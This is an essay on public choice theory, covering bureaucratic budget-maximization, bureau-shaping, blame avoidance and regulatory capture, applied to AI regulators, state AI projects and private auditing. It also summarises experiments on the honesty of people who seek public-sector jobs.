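The economist David Friedman doubts that officials want large budgets for their own sake. His *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* compares an official who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms with one who has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second official.

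Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had built this objection into a model in 1974. In their model, officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the total budget minus the lowest cost of doing the work. Weimer (2013) explains in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, an obituary of Niskanen, that civil service rules stop officials from keeping this money, so they spend it on perquisites and an easier life, for instance by not making sure that all staff are kept fully busy. They also have to hide the surplus, because a legislature that discovered the true costs would offer a smaller budget the next year.

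Niskanen adopted a version of this view in 1975 and later said economists should drop budget maximization completely in favour of it. The revised model predicts waste instead of overproduction. In the AI example, the gap between benefit and cost is widest at 20 blocks, so officials who can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer buy the efficient number but charge $1.6 billion for what should cost $800 million.

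| Bargain | Blocks bought | Budget ($ billion) | Lowest possible cost ($ billion) | Legislature's gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it or leave it, officials want a large budget | 40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Take it or leave it, officials want spare money | 20 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Price per block, legislature reveals its demand | 25 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Price per block, legislature hides its demand | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
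| One private contractor, legislature reveals its demand | 13 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Officials share some of the spare money with the politicians who oversee their agency. According to Niskanen, these politicians can threaten the agency with closer scrutiny, so it placates them by spending some of the money as they wish, for example on jobs and contracts in their districts. Neither side then has much reason to cut the waste.

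Some officials, whom the economist Anthony Downs called "zealots", care most about what their agency produces. They would cut waste to pay for more output, so the result is again the programme with 40 blocks. Niskanen, who considered himself a zealot for efficiency, thought that zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who want to spend the money on other things.

These revisions make the theory more plausible but harder to test, because they allow for an agency producing too much, too little, or the right amount at too high a price. McGuire (1981), in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, found that existing research did not support the original version's predictions.

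### Officials who prefer a small office

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy objected that "budget" can mean two things. His *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985) separates the money an agency spends on itself from the whole budget of its programme, much of which may go straight to contractors or other public bodies. Niskanen used the first to explain officials' motives and the second to explain the growth of government. In the AI example, nearly all of the $2.4 billion goes to suppliers, and the programme's director may get little from it except more contracts to manage.

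Campaigning for a larger budget also takes effort, and the whole agency shares the reward, so Olson's collective action problem arises inside government too. Senior officials can often benefit more from changing the kind of work they do.

In Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, senior officials want interesting, prestigious work close to political power, and would rather advise ministers than manage thousands of clerks. They may therefore accept cuts to their programmes if they can reorganise their departments into small policy offices and hand the routine work to other agencies or contractors.

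Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the bureau-shaping explanation on a British reform that moved much of the government's routine work into separate agencies from 1988. They drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. They found that politicians had played the main part in creating the agencies, that some officials enjoyed management, and that senior officials ended up doing more of it. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and they may have remembered their motives as better than they were. Still, the reform is weaker evidence for bureau-shaping than it first appears, because officials can benefit from a change they did not bring about.

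In a later account, *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) expects different results from different kinds of agency. Senior defence officials may provide too much, while senior welfare officials may cut budgets too far or let queues grow. An AI safety office could provide too much or too little. Its director might enjoy advising the prime minister on frontier models but show little interest in hiring 500 inspectors to check data centres.

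### Legislators who control agencies after all

All these models give officials considerable freedom. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran challenged this in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), a study of the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission pursued ambitious consumer protection cases in the 1970s, until Congress turned against it at the end of the decade. Many observers concluded that Congress was finally resisting an agency that had escaped its control. Weingast and Moran argued that the commission had been doing what its Senate overseers wanted, and that its trouble began when less sympathetic senators replaced several of them.

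This view became known as congressional dominance. Legislators control budgets, can block appointments and can embarrass officials at public hearings. Officials who expect punishment will avoid provoking it, so legislators may seldom need to intervene. A lack of hearings could therefore mean that nobody controls an agency, or that legislators control it completely. To tell which, researchers have to check whether the agency's decisions change when the members of its oversight committee change.

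Legislators also don't need to watch an agency all the time. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in 1984 that legislators can wait for complaints from the people the agency affects, as a fire brigade waits for an alarm. AI companies have the staff to complain the day after a strict decision, but the people put at risk by a lenient one may not find out until an accident happens.

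Control by legislators also differs from control by the public. According to *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003), a textbook chapter on public choice, members of the US House agriculture committee tend to come from farming districts, and a committee member who discovers a serious violation may keep it secret and use it to bargain with the agency. If most members of an AI committee came from districts with large data centres, we could expect a generous budget for computing power whatever the officials wanted.

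Niskanen eventually accepted that many of the problems he had blamed on agencies began in the legislature. He did not know how much of the responsibility each bore, and compared the question to asking which blade of a pair of scissors does the cutting.

### Why officials fear blame

Officials also want to keep their jobs, and some mistakes put those jobs at much greater risk than others. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The imbalance is even greater for regulators, because journalists can name the people killed by a product and the official who approved it, but nobody knows who would have been saved by a product that was delayed. Critics have long made this complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration.

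Suppose a new AI model would bring benefits of $500 million but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so on average the public gains from its release. The official in charge expects to be blamed for any accident but to get little credit for the benefits, so she counts all of the harm and only 5% of the benefits. She weighs $25 million against $100 million and refuses to approve the model. She would approve it only if the chance of an accident were below 0.25%, even though the public would gain on average at any chance below 5%.

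Blame avoidance pushes a safety regulator toward caution, whereas corrosive capture would make her too lenient. Her caution can still help incumbents, who can wait longer for approval than newcomers can. It may also take the form of paperwork that would protect her at an inquiry but does little to prevent accidents.

The incentive to be cautious weakens for the largest disasters. An official can lose her career only once, so an accident that costs $10 trillion may frighten her little more than one that costs $10 billion. She also has less to fear from harm that appears years after she has left, or that nobody can trace to her decision. A regulator who is too strict about embarrassing failures could therefore still be too relaxed about catastrophes.

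The incentive reverses when political leaders want speed. If a president announces that the country is losing a race to build advanced AI, delay becomes a visible failure that can be blamed on a particular official. Suppose the official now expects all of the blame for lost benefits but only a fifth of the blame for an accident, because her superiors would protect her from the rest. She would approve the same model even if the chance of an accident were as high as 25%. This would look like capture by industry to an outsider, even if no company had done anything to influence her.

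### What to expect from three AI agencies

The models' predictions are most alike for a military AI programme. Secrecy hides its costs, its output is hard to measure, and its officials can describe what they want as a requirement. Niskanen thought budget maximization might be stronger in the armed forces, where people can win promotion only within their own service. Suppliers and legislators with bases or factories in their districts would support expansion, and officials would be blamed more for falling behind a rival than for spending too much. We should therefore expect the programme to cost too much and move too fast. The models differ on whether the extra money would buy unnecessary systems or be lost to inefficiency.

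A national AI laboratory would probably attract more zealots, since people who want to build advanced AI would apply to work there. They might waste little and spend every spare dollar on computing power. A well-run laboratory could therefore be more dangerous if it built larger models than its safety staff could test. Fear of blame would restrain it only if outsiders could discover its mistakes, and a secret laboratory that supervises itself can hide all but the worst ones. Legislators could demand access, but the few who got it might use what they learned to bargain for contracts.

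The models' predictions conflict most over an AI safety office. If its officials want a large budget, they will ask for more staff and more tests than the risks justify. The bureau-shaping model predicts a small group of experts who advise ministers and leave routine testing to contractors. Fear of blame would make the office slow and strict until its leaders demanded speed. Under congressional dominance, the office would be as strict as its oversight committee wanted. A proposal to halve the office's budget but keep its policy staff and its access to ministers would distinguish two of these models, because officials would fight it under Niskanen's original model but might accept it under Dunleavy's.

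## The case made against AI regulators and state AI projects, and the replies

Several writers have used general models of regulatory capture and official self-interest to argue against government control of AI. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok makes the broadest version of the argument in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), an essay that drew long replies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Others focus on capture by AI companies and by the professions that AI threatens. The economists John Cochrane and James Broughel have also opposed new AI regulation.

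Put together, the case has six premises:

1. Officials mostly serve their own interests, which reward them for benefits that come soon, stay within the country and go to organised groups.
2. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so officials will neglect it.
3. Governments want powerful AI for war and for controlling their own populations, so they will push its development forward even while they restrict private companies.
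4. AI companies, and the professions that AI threatens, will shape the rules to suit themselves.
5. Safety advocates cannot reliably prevent this, because other interests will take over the laws they win.
6. Private developers, under the law as it stands, would do less harm than a government with these incentives.

If all six premises are true, giving governments more control over AI would make it more dangerous. Tabarrok never states the sixth outright. He admits that private incentives are far from perfect, and says that those who want government to correct them must first show that it can. But because a bad regulator may still be better than none, his conclusion depends on the sixth premise.

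### Short-sighted officials and short-sighted companies

As evidence that officials neglect distant harm, Tabarrok points out that governments leave large debts to future taxpayers, and spend billions subsidising fossil fuels while neglecting remedies such as a carbon tax. (Many governments do now charge for carbon emissions, so the neglect is not complete.)

A commenter called cousin_it found it strange to conclude from this that we should entrust the risk of human extinction to companies, which care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners have a reason to look ahead, because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil in his last season, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. cousin_it thought this answer proved too much, because if elected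 representatives followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder as soon as they took office, and democracy would be pointless.

The farmer example shows that owners can care about the future, but the soil belongs to the farmer. If his pesticide poisons the next village, his farm loses value only to the extent that buyers expect the village to sue. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion causes an accident that costs $10 trillion. Its shareholders can lose at most $500 billion, or 5% of the damage, however far ahead they look. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, so the remaining dispute is whether officials would improve them.

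He also wrote in 2024 that no government would consider rules against misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human interests. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. According to the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), these laws require developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and to report serious incidents. These are light duties, but legislators who cared only about the next election and their own state's voters would have had little reason to impose them.

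### Military ambitions

Nuclear technology is Tabarrok's main example of what governments do with a dangerous invention. They regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while racing one another to build the most destructive weapons in history. He expects AI regulation to similarly slow progress overall but speed up the worst uses relative to the rest.

David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on another forum, objected that "amount of government" combines separate choices, since a government can leave private developers alone and still spend heavily on military AI, or restrict them and spend nothing. Mathers added that much of the basic science comes from commercial work, so rules that slow companies down would also slow the military, whatever the government intended. A commenter on LessWrong argued that governments already know about advanced AI and that the absence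 of regulation does not stop them from building it.

These replies work well when the argument about military ambitions is made against regulators. They do not help a state AI laboratory, which could turn its models over to the armed forces without asking anyone. Regulation and military use are not completely separate either. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an international system to oversee frontier AI, admits that a powerful coordinator could use safety reports to spy on what companies' models can do. Such a coordinator could also force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, demand secret access to their systems, or punish those that had fallen out of political favour. A regulator that only receives published documents could do much less of this than one with access to the models.

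### Who would capture an AI regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball expects AI companies to influence a central regulator even if nobody is corrupt. The risks of a frontier model are hard to measure, and developers know more about them than officials do, so officials find it hard not to defer to developers.

Ball also expects pressure from AI's opponents. Teachers, doctors, bankers, lawyers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and they include some of the most powerful lobbies in the United States. One agency with authority over every frontier model would give them a single place to ask for protection. They might ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks a legislature should settle such conflicts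 openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

Protection of this kind would slow AI down, as some safety advocates want, but it would slow the wrong uses. A rule that lawyers must check AI-written contracts, for example, wouldn't stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Ball also concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. This makes protective capture less likely than the theory suggests, but it is not evidence against corrosive capture.

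In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf asks what makes AI especially vulnerable to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws three features from Metcalf's paper. The first is rapid innovation, which makes officials' knowledge go out of date, so they have to keep asking the industry for more. The second is companies' superior information, which lets them answer in ways that suit them, for instance by presenting their own internal practices as "best practices" that rivals will struggle to adopt. The third is the concentration of resources in a few companies, which can pay for lobbyists and lawyers and share the cost among themselves.

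Hiring experts solves only part of this problem. Dickinson cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, on a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. But even an expert official would not know how each company adjusts its models while they are in use or weighs one risk against another.

Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. The legislators relied partly on wording and advice from lobbyists, who tried to soften the bill rather than defeat it. Small firms were expected to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs, according to the state's own assessment. Dickinson still accepts that the law gave users meaningful new rights, and does not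 think anyone acted in bad faith. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture at most, because the public may well have gained from the law.

### Whether good laws turn bad

Tabarrok argues that the most AI safety advocates could hope for is to match the success of the American environmental movement of the 1970s. That movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He argues that the law now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels, because oil, gas and highways have exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed railways lack. He expects similar interests to end up controlling AI licensing, because it would work in a similar way.

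A commenter called tlevin replied that Tabarrok's argument confuses two claims. Governments may regulate AI badly by default, but it doesn't follow that campaigning for a particular rule does harm. To show that, one would need evidence that failures like the environmental act are more common than successes, or more like AI. Tlevin's list of successes includes the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that bad rules will come anyway because other groups are asking for them, and that safety advocates who stay away let those groups shape the rules. Germany's spending on solar research in the early 2000s did a great deal of good, and people could support it without supporting the country's other energy policies.

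Tabarrok granted much of this but thought that even narrow campaigns have side effects, because fear of AI can be used to justify unrelated policies. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then said Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. The anecdote shows how easily politicians can redirect a warning, but not how often bad laws follow. Neither side counted cases, and the few famous laws each cited can't settle which outcome is more typical.

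### Compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, disputed the sixth premise on Tabarrok's LessWrong page. He wrote that advocates of regulation already know it often misfires, but expect even worse if nobody regulates AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Kokotajlo acknowledged the risk of capture, recalling that he had told the AI researcher Richard Ngo it was the most likely outcome.

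Ngo replied that desperation is a poor guide. If you think everything is doomed, your best hope is that you are wrong, and if you are, drastic intervention could ruin a situation that would have turned out well. Ngo thought that the strict regulation some advocates want had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself. It could produce a totalitarian state, or put governments in charge of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which they might do worse than companies. Kokotajlo asked which proposals carried these risks. The question matters because a duty to publish test results is less likely to lead to totalitarianism than a state monopoly on AI development.

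In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, which compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one. He argued that the proper comparison is between arrangements that could really exist. Dickinson uses the point against people who see a flaw in the market and propose a law as if wise and impartial officials would carry it out.

The rule also applies in the other direction, since listing the failings of regulators does not show that unregulated developers would do better. Developers would still be subject to law without a regulator. Ball notes that American courts can probably already hold them liable for some harms under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Dickinson thinks judges should go on adapting such general laws to AI case by case. Ball doubts that this suits misuse of frontier models, because judges and juries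 without expertise would set the first standards in whatever cases happened to arise. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company, which may not be the one most at fault. The choice is therefore between a regulator that companies may capture and courts that act mostly after the harm has occurred.

### Which estimates decide the matter

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would need to estimate. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe without any new policy is 10%, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, so each percentage point of risk is worth $1 trillion. A policy that works lowers the risk by r percentage points. One that fails, because companies capture it or politicians abuse it, raises the risk by d points. The chance of failure is q, and the policy costs k trillion dollars in delayed benefits either way. It is worth adopting if

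(1 − q)r − qd > k

which means that the chance of failure must be lower than (r − k)/(r + d). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Fall in risk if it works (points) | Rise in risk if it fails (points) | Cost ($ trillion) | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Licensing | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Single state-run project | 7 | 10 | 2 | 29% |

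The chance of capture matters less here than what a captured regulator would do. If a failed licensing system merely left the risk at 10%, as ordinary corrosive capture might, licensing would be worth adopting unless the chance of failure exceeded 87.5%. Most of the public choice literature concerns failures of this kind, in which the public pays for protection it does not get. To argue successfully against licensing, Tabarrok must make the stronger claim that a failed regulator makes a catastrophe more likely than having no regulator would.

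The size of the original danger matters just as much. If the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, and each policy's effects on the risk are a tenth as large, licensing does more harm than good even if it never fails, but the duty to disclose is still worthwhile if it works at least half the time.

Kokotajlo and another commenter, Matthew Barnett, disagreed in this way about a one-year pause in AI development, and the disagreement did not require different views on regulatory capture. About 0.7% of people die each year, and Barnett counted those deaths as the harm from waiting a year for AI that might save them. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total chance of disaster at not much more than 10%, which left little room for any policy to improve the odds that much.

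### Disclosure, licensing and a single project

At a minimum, Kokotajlo proposed requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that their systems have the intended goals and limits. A company has little to gain from capturing an official who only receives public documents, since journalists, rivals and researchers can read them too. But it can still publish as little as possible. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by describing its safety practices in brief and general terms, and the law gives the state no realistic way to demand more.

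Licensing gives companies a reason to buy influence over officials, who can refuse them permission to sell their products. Kokotajlo thought that the policies most discussed in 2024, which combined tests of models with safety measures based on the results, ran a high risk of capture. He feared a pause that applied to everyone except the large companies that most needed to stop, and said this was part of the reason he had left OpenAI. He thought a complete pause would be harder to capture than a more complicated rule. This is plausible, because an exemption from a general ban is easier to notice than a lenient test, which may escape attention for years. But even a complete pause needs a definition of what must stop, and governments would probably want an exception for military work.

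At the other extreme, Kokotajlo suggested moving all AGI research into one United Nations project. Many countries could watch the work, have their own experts question the evidence for safety, and vote on each major new training run. This would answer some of the objections to a national laboratory, because rival governments would have reasons to expose one another's abuses. But those governments would also have to give up a military advantage that, on Tabarrok's account, they want more than safety. Ball currently sees no path to such an agreement. By Demsetz's rule, the more realistic alternative is a national project run by one government, and Ngo's fears about totalitarianism and poor alignment apply most strongly to that kind of project.

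### Regulators that compete for customers

Some writers accept much of the criticism of central regulators but still want someone to check AI companies. The best-known design comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes that government set the results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while government would check their results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that fell short.

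Hadfield and Clark give the example of terrorists who might use a frontier model to make biological weapons. A government would require developers to hire a licensed company for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. A public panel of experts would license only companies whose methods gave high confidence that the model would not help terrorists make such weapons. The testing companies would then have a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper tests. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government employees would invent them.

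The design removes some causes of capture. Officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, and would get information from several of those regulators. A regulator could also expose a competitor that cheated. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in such markets, predicts that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one public body, but its model does not include capture, so this is a conjecture.

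Hadfield and Clark admit that private regulators may help their customers cheat, and that competition may fail if there are too few AI companies. Frontier AI already has this problem. If four developers divided their business equally between two regulators, each regulator would lose half its income by offending one customer. Government would also find it hardest to check regulators' work on the gravest dangers. It can count self-driving car accidents and revoke a regulator's licence if there are too many, but it cannot wait for several biological attacks before judging a regulator. It would have to rely on the expert panel's judgement, which would give companies and politicians good reason to influence the panel.

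Metcalf's review of proposals for preventing capture found them inadequate or underdeveloped, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Hadfield and Clark say their own system cannot work if governments are unwilling to supervise it. They cite the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for the ratings that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were largely safe from lawsuits, and no government body formally supervised them.

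### Who pays the auditor

Ball borrows from this design but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to certify AI developers and audit them once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims when other people misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks private bodies would hire more flexibly and adopt new technology faster than an agency could. He also doubts Congress would pay for a good agency, since it has underfunded the office that enforces chip export controls despite support from both parties. That underfunding also counts against the view that every agency secures too large a budget.

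To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would have every developer a certifier had approved lose protection if the commission revoked its licence for negligence, including developers that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing, and the protection is worth $500 million. The lenient certifier is still the better choice if the yearly chance of revocation is below 4%. The rule therefore deters developers only if they believe the commission will act, and the commission may hesitate if revocation would expose the country's three largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

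Bullock sees the same weakness in the Illinois law, which requires audits of frontier developers. Developers hire and pay their own auditors, so auditors will tend to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He expects that eventually little except the uncertain threat of lawsuits would discourage a company from hiring an auditor who approves everything. Ball's plan would remove much of that threat, since it protects certified companies from lawsuits over misuse. It would be safer to protect developers only against claims below a certain size, which Ball allows as a variation.

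The two also disagree about how much power the supervisor should have. Ball would deny the commission broad authority to make rules, because he fears that politicians would use it for other purposes. Bullock thinks such authority could make audits work. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal office license private auditors (which the bill calls "independent verification organizations") and set rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. Bullock welcomes this plan, but notes that even under it, it is unclear whether a developer would have to act on an auditor's criticism.

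Regulators can also be captured through their staff, because the people best able to audit frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making staff sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. Government could also choose each developer's auditor by lot and pay the auditor from a tax on the industry, so that no developer could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. But officials would then decide which auditors entered the lottery and how much they were paid, and a government could use both decisions to punish a company or favour a friend.

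## Experiments and budget studies on whether officials serve themselves

Licensing, disclosure and even competing private regulators all leave some decisions to officials, so how well they work depends partly on what kind of people become officials and what they do in office. Researchers have studied the first question with dice, recruitment posters and gifts to charity, and the second with surprise inspections, requests for meetings and budget records.

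### Whether dishonest people want government jobs

Few people will admit in a survey that they would take bribes, so Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, gave 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, a chance to cheat without being caught. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and earned half a rupee per point. An honest student would score about 147 on average. Half reported about 164 or more, a score an honest student would reach only about one time in 20.

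About 43% of the students wanted a government job. Those who scored above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want one than those who scored below it, though that gap could fairly easily be due to chance (it is significant only at the 10% level). Across the whole range of scores, the share who wanted one rose by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation (21 points) in the score, which is significant at the 1% level. Students who kept more of a 50-rupee gift instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

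To test whether the dice game predicts behaviour at work, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize. Inspectors had made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over more than two years and found the nurses present only about half the time. Nurses with above-median dice scores were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent while being paid. The nurses' answers to questions about bribery and promotion didn't predict absence.

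The effect on the pool of applicants is modest. If half of all students are high scorers, a 6.3-point gap means they make up about 54% of those who want government jobs. Most of the dishonesty in an Indian government office would exist even if honest and dishonest students were equally keen to join.

In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern among 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported the number they had thought of, earning two kroner (about 33 cents) if it matched. They did this 40 times. An honest player matches one roll in six. Someone who cheats in a fraction θ of the rounds reports a match in 1/6 + (5/6)θ of them, so a student's cheating rate can be estimated from the number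 of matches, Y:

θ = (6/5)(Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who reports 20 matches, for example, has an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers, out of eight, cheated less than the others, but they still cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the rest.

### Why India and Denmark differ

Money seems to be part of the explanation. Danish students who ranked pay among the most important features of a job cheated more and were 20 percentage points less likely to prefer public administration. Those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to prefer it. Once Barfort and colleagues accounted for both, the gap in cheating fell from ten points to seven. Graduates in these subjects started on about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less in the public sector than in the private sector, so students who cared most about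 money had a good reason to choose the private sector. By contrast, many developing countries with serious corruption pay officials more than private employers do.

Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between their favourite public job and their favourite private job at nine pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. The difference in cheating shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one. These choices were hypothetical, but the students' stated preferences predicted the jobs they later took. Among the 155 who had started work by the end of 2017, the link between cheating and actual jobs was about as strong as in the main results, but the group was too small for the link to be statistically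 significant.

Opportunities for corruption may also matter, since officials willing to take bribes can add them to their salaries in India but would rarely get the chance in Denmark. The experiment couldn't test this explanation because it didn't vary those opportunities. Other experiments have had mixed results. One with Indonesian students found no link between bribery in a game and wanting a public job, while one at two Indian universities found more dishonesty at the university that prepared students for public careers.

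Public choice theory usually assumes that officials are about as self-interested as anyone else. These experiments suggest that whether they are depends on the country and the job. If low corruption attracts honest recruits, who then keep corruption low, a government's past record is a better guide to its future officials than a general theory is.

### Whether ambition drives out public spirit

If people who care about money are less honest, a government might do best to offer modest careers and hire people who want to serve. The Zambian government faced this choice in 2010, when it created a new civil service post for health workers in remote villages. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested the two approaches in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* by randomly dividing 48 districts into two groups. Recruitment posters advertised the chance to rise to jobs such as nurse or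 clinical officer in one group, and the chance to serve the community in the other. Everyone hired then learned about the same career prospects and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied and who had been chosen, not what they hoped to gain.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants also scored slightly lower on a measure of public spirit (2.34 against 2.51), which combined their wish to stay in the community with how closely they identified with it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference disappeared among the strongest applicants. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that people who could earn more elsewhere will apply for a village health job only if they care about the work. The local panels that chose the health workers gave most weight to ability.

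The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children was 25% lower in the places they served. Ambition therefore did not detectably reduce public spirit among the people hired, and the public benefited greatly from their ability.

But visiting more households helped the villagers and probably the health worker's career too, and nobody was offering her money to skip a house. A safety tester may advance her career most by pleasing the company whose model she is testing, and the Zambian experiment had no equivalent of that company. It shows that ambitious people can serve the public well when doing so also serves their ambition.

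### What donors get from politicians

Officials also answer to legislators, who have to raise money for elections. It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether donations buy legislators' attention, because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by working with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted U.S. House members to co-sponsor a ban on a chemical.

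In the summer of 2013 the group emailed 191 congressional offices of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The email to a randomly chosen third of the offices described the members as donors, and the email to the rest described them as constituents. Neither version said that the members had donated to the legislator being asked to meet them.

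| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff or the member | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donor" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to whom it met. A senior person came to the meeting in 12 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations and in 7 of the other 127. These numbers are small, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain.

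The experiment offers no evidence that access influenced legislators' decisions. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the email. The House never voted on the bill. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The offices' motives are also unclear. They may have hoped for donations, or expected donors to know more about the issue or to represent the views of other party activists.

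Kalla and Broockman think that wealthy donors who give large cheques in person would gain at least as much access as the donors in their experiment did. That seems likely, but a leading AI company has other ways to get a senior meeting, since legislators want to know what its next model can do. The experiment may therefore be more useful for understanding the company's opponents. A group of citizens worried about AI, with no donors among its members, would probably have to explain its case to a junior assistant. If legislators then question an AI office mainly about the complaints they have heard from senior visitors, donors' access will affect the office even if its own staff never meet a donor.

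### Whether officials seek, win and enjoy larger budgets

The budget-maximization hypothesis claims that officials ask for larger budgets, that they get them, and that they personally gain from them. Two Canadian political scientists, André Blais and Stéphane Dion, gathered evidence on the hypothesis in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). The evidence supports the first claim much better than the other two.

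Officials usually ask for more money than they had the year before. This doesn't tell us much about their motives, because a selfish official and a devoted one may make the same request. Officials may also ask for more than they want because they expect a cut. If the finance ministry takes 10% off every request, an agency that needs $100 million has to ask for about $111 million. Asking for more is also different from asking for as much as possible. An official who requests a 5% increase every year may have decided that a larger request would damage her reputation with the people who set her budget.

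It is harder to establish whether officials get what they ask for. An agency's budget may grow because its officials bargained well, because voters wanted more of the service, or because a legislator wanted jobs in his district. Niskanen's original model predicts that an agency will produce up to twice the efficient amount, but nobody can observe the efficient amount directly, so a researcher who finds a large agency cannot tell whether it is too large. The evidence Blais and Dion gathered suggests that officials have some influence over their budgets but cannot make legislators accept whatever they propose.

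The claim that officials gain from larger budgets has the weakest support. If they wanted large budgets for selfish reasons, we might expect those in fast-growing agencies to earn more. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), by the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, found at most a weak link between agency growth and pay among US federal employees. This is largely because civil service rules fix pay by grade and length of service, so an official's salary does not double when the agency doubles in size, and officials in shrinking agencies are fairly safe.

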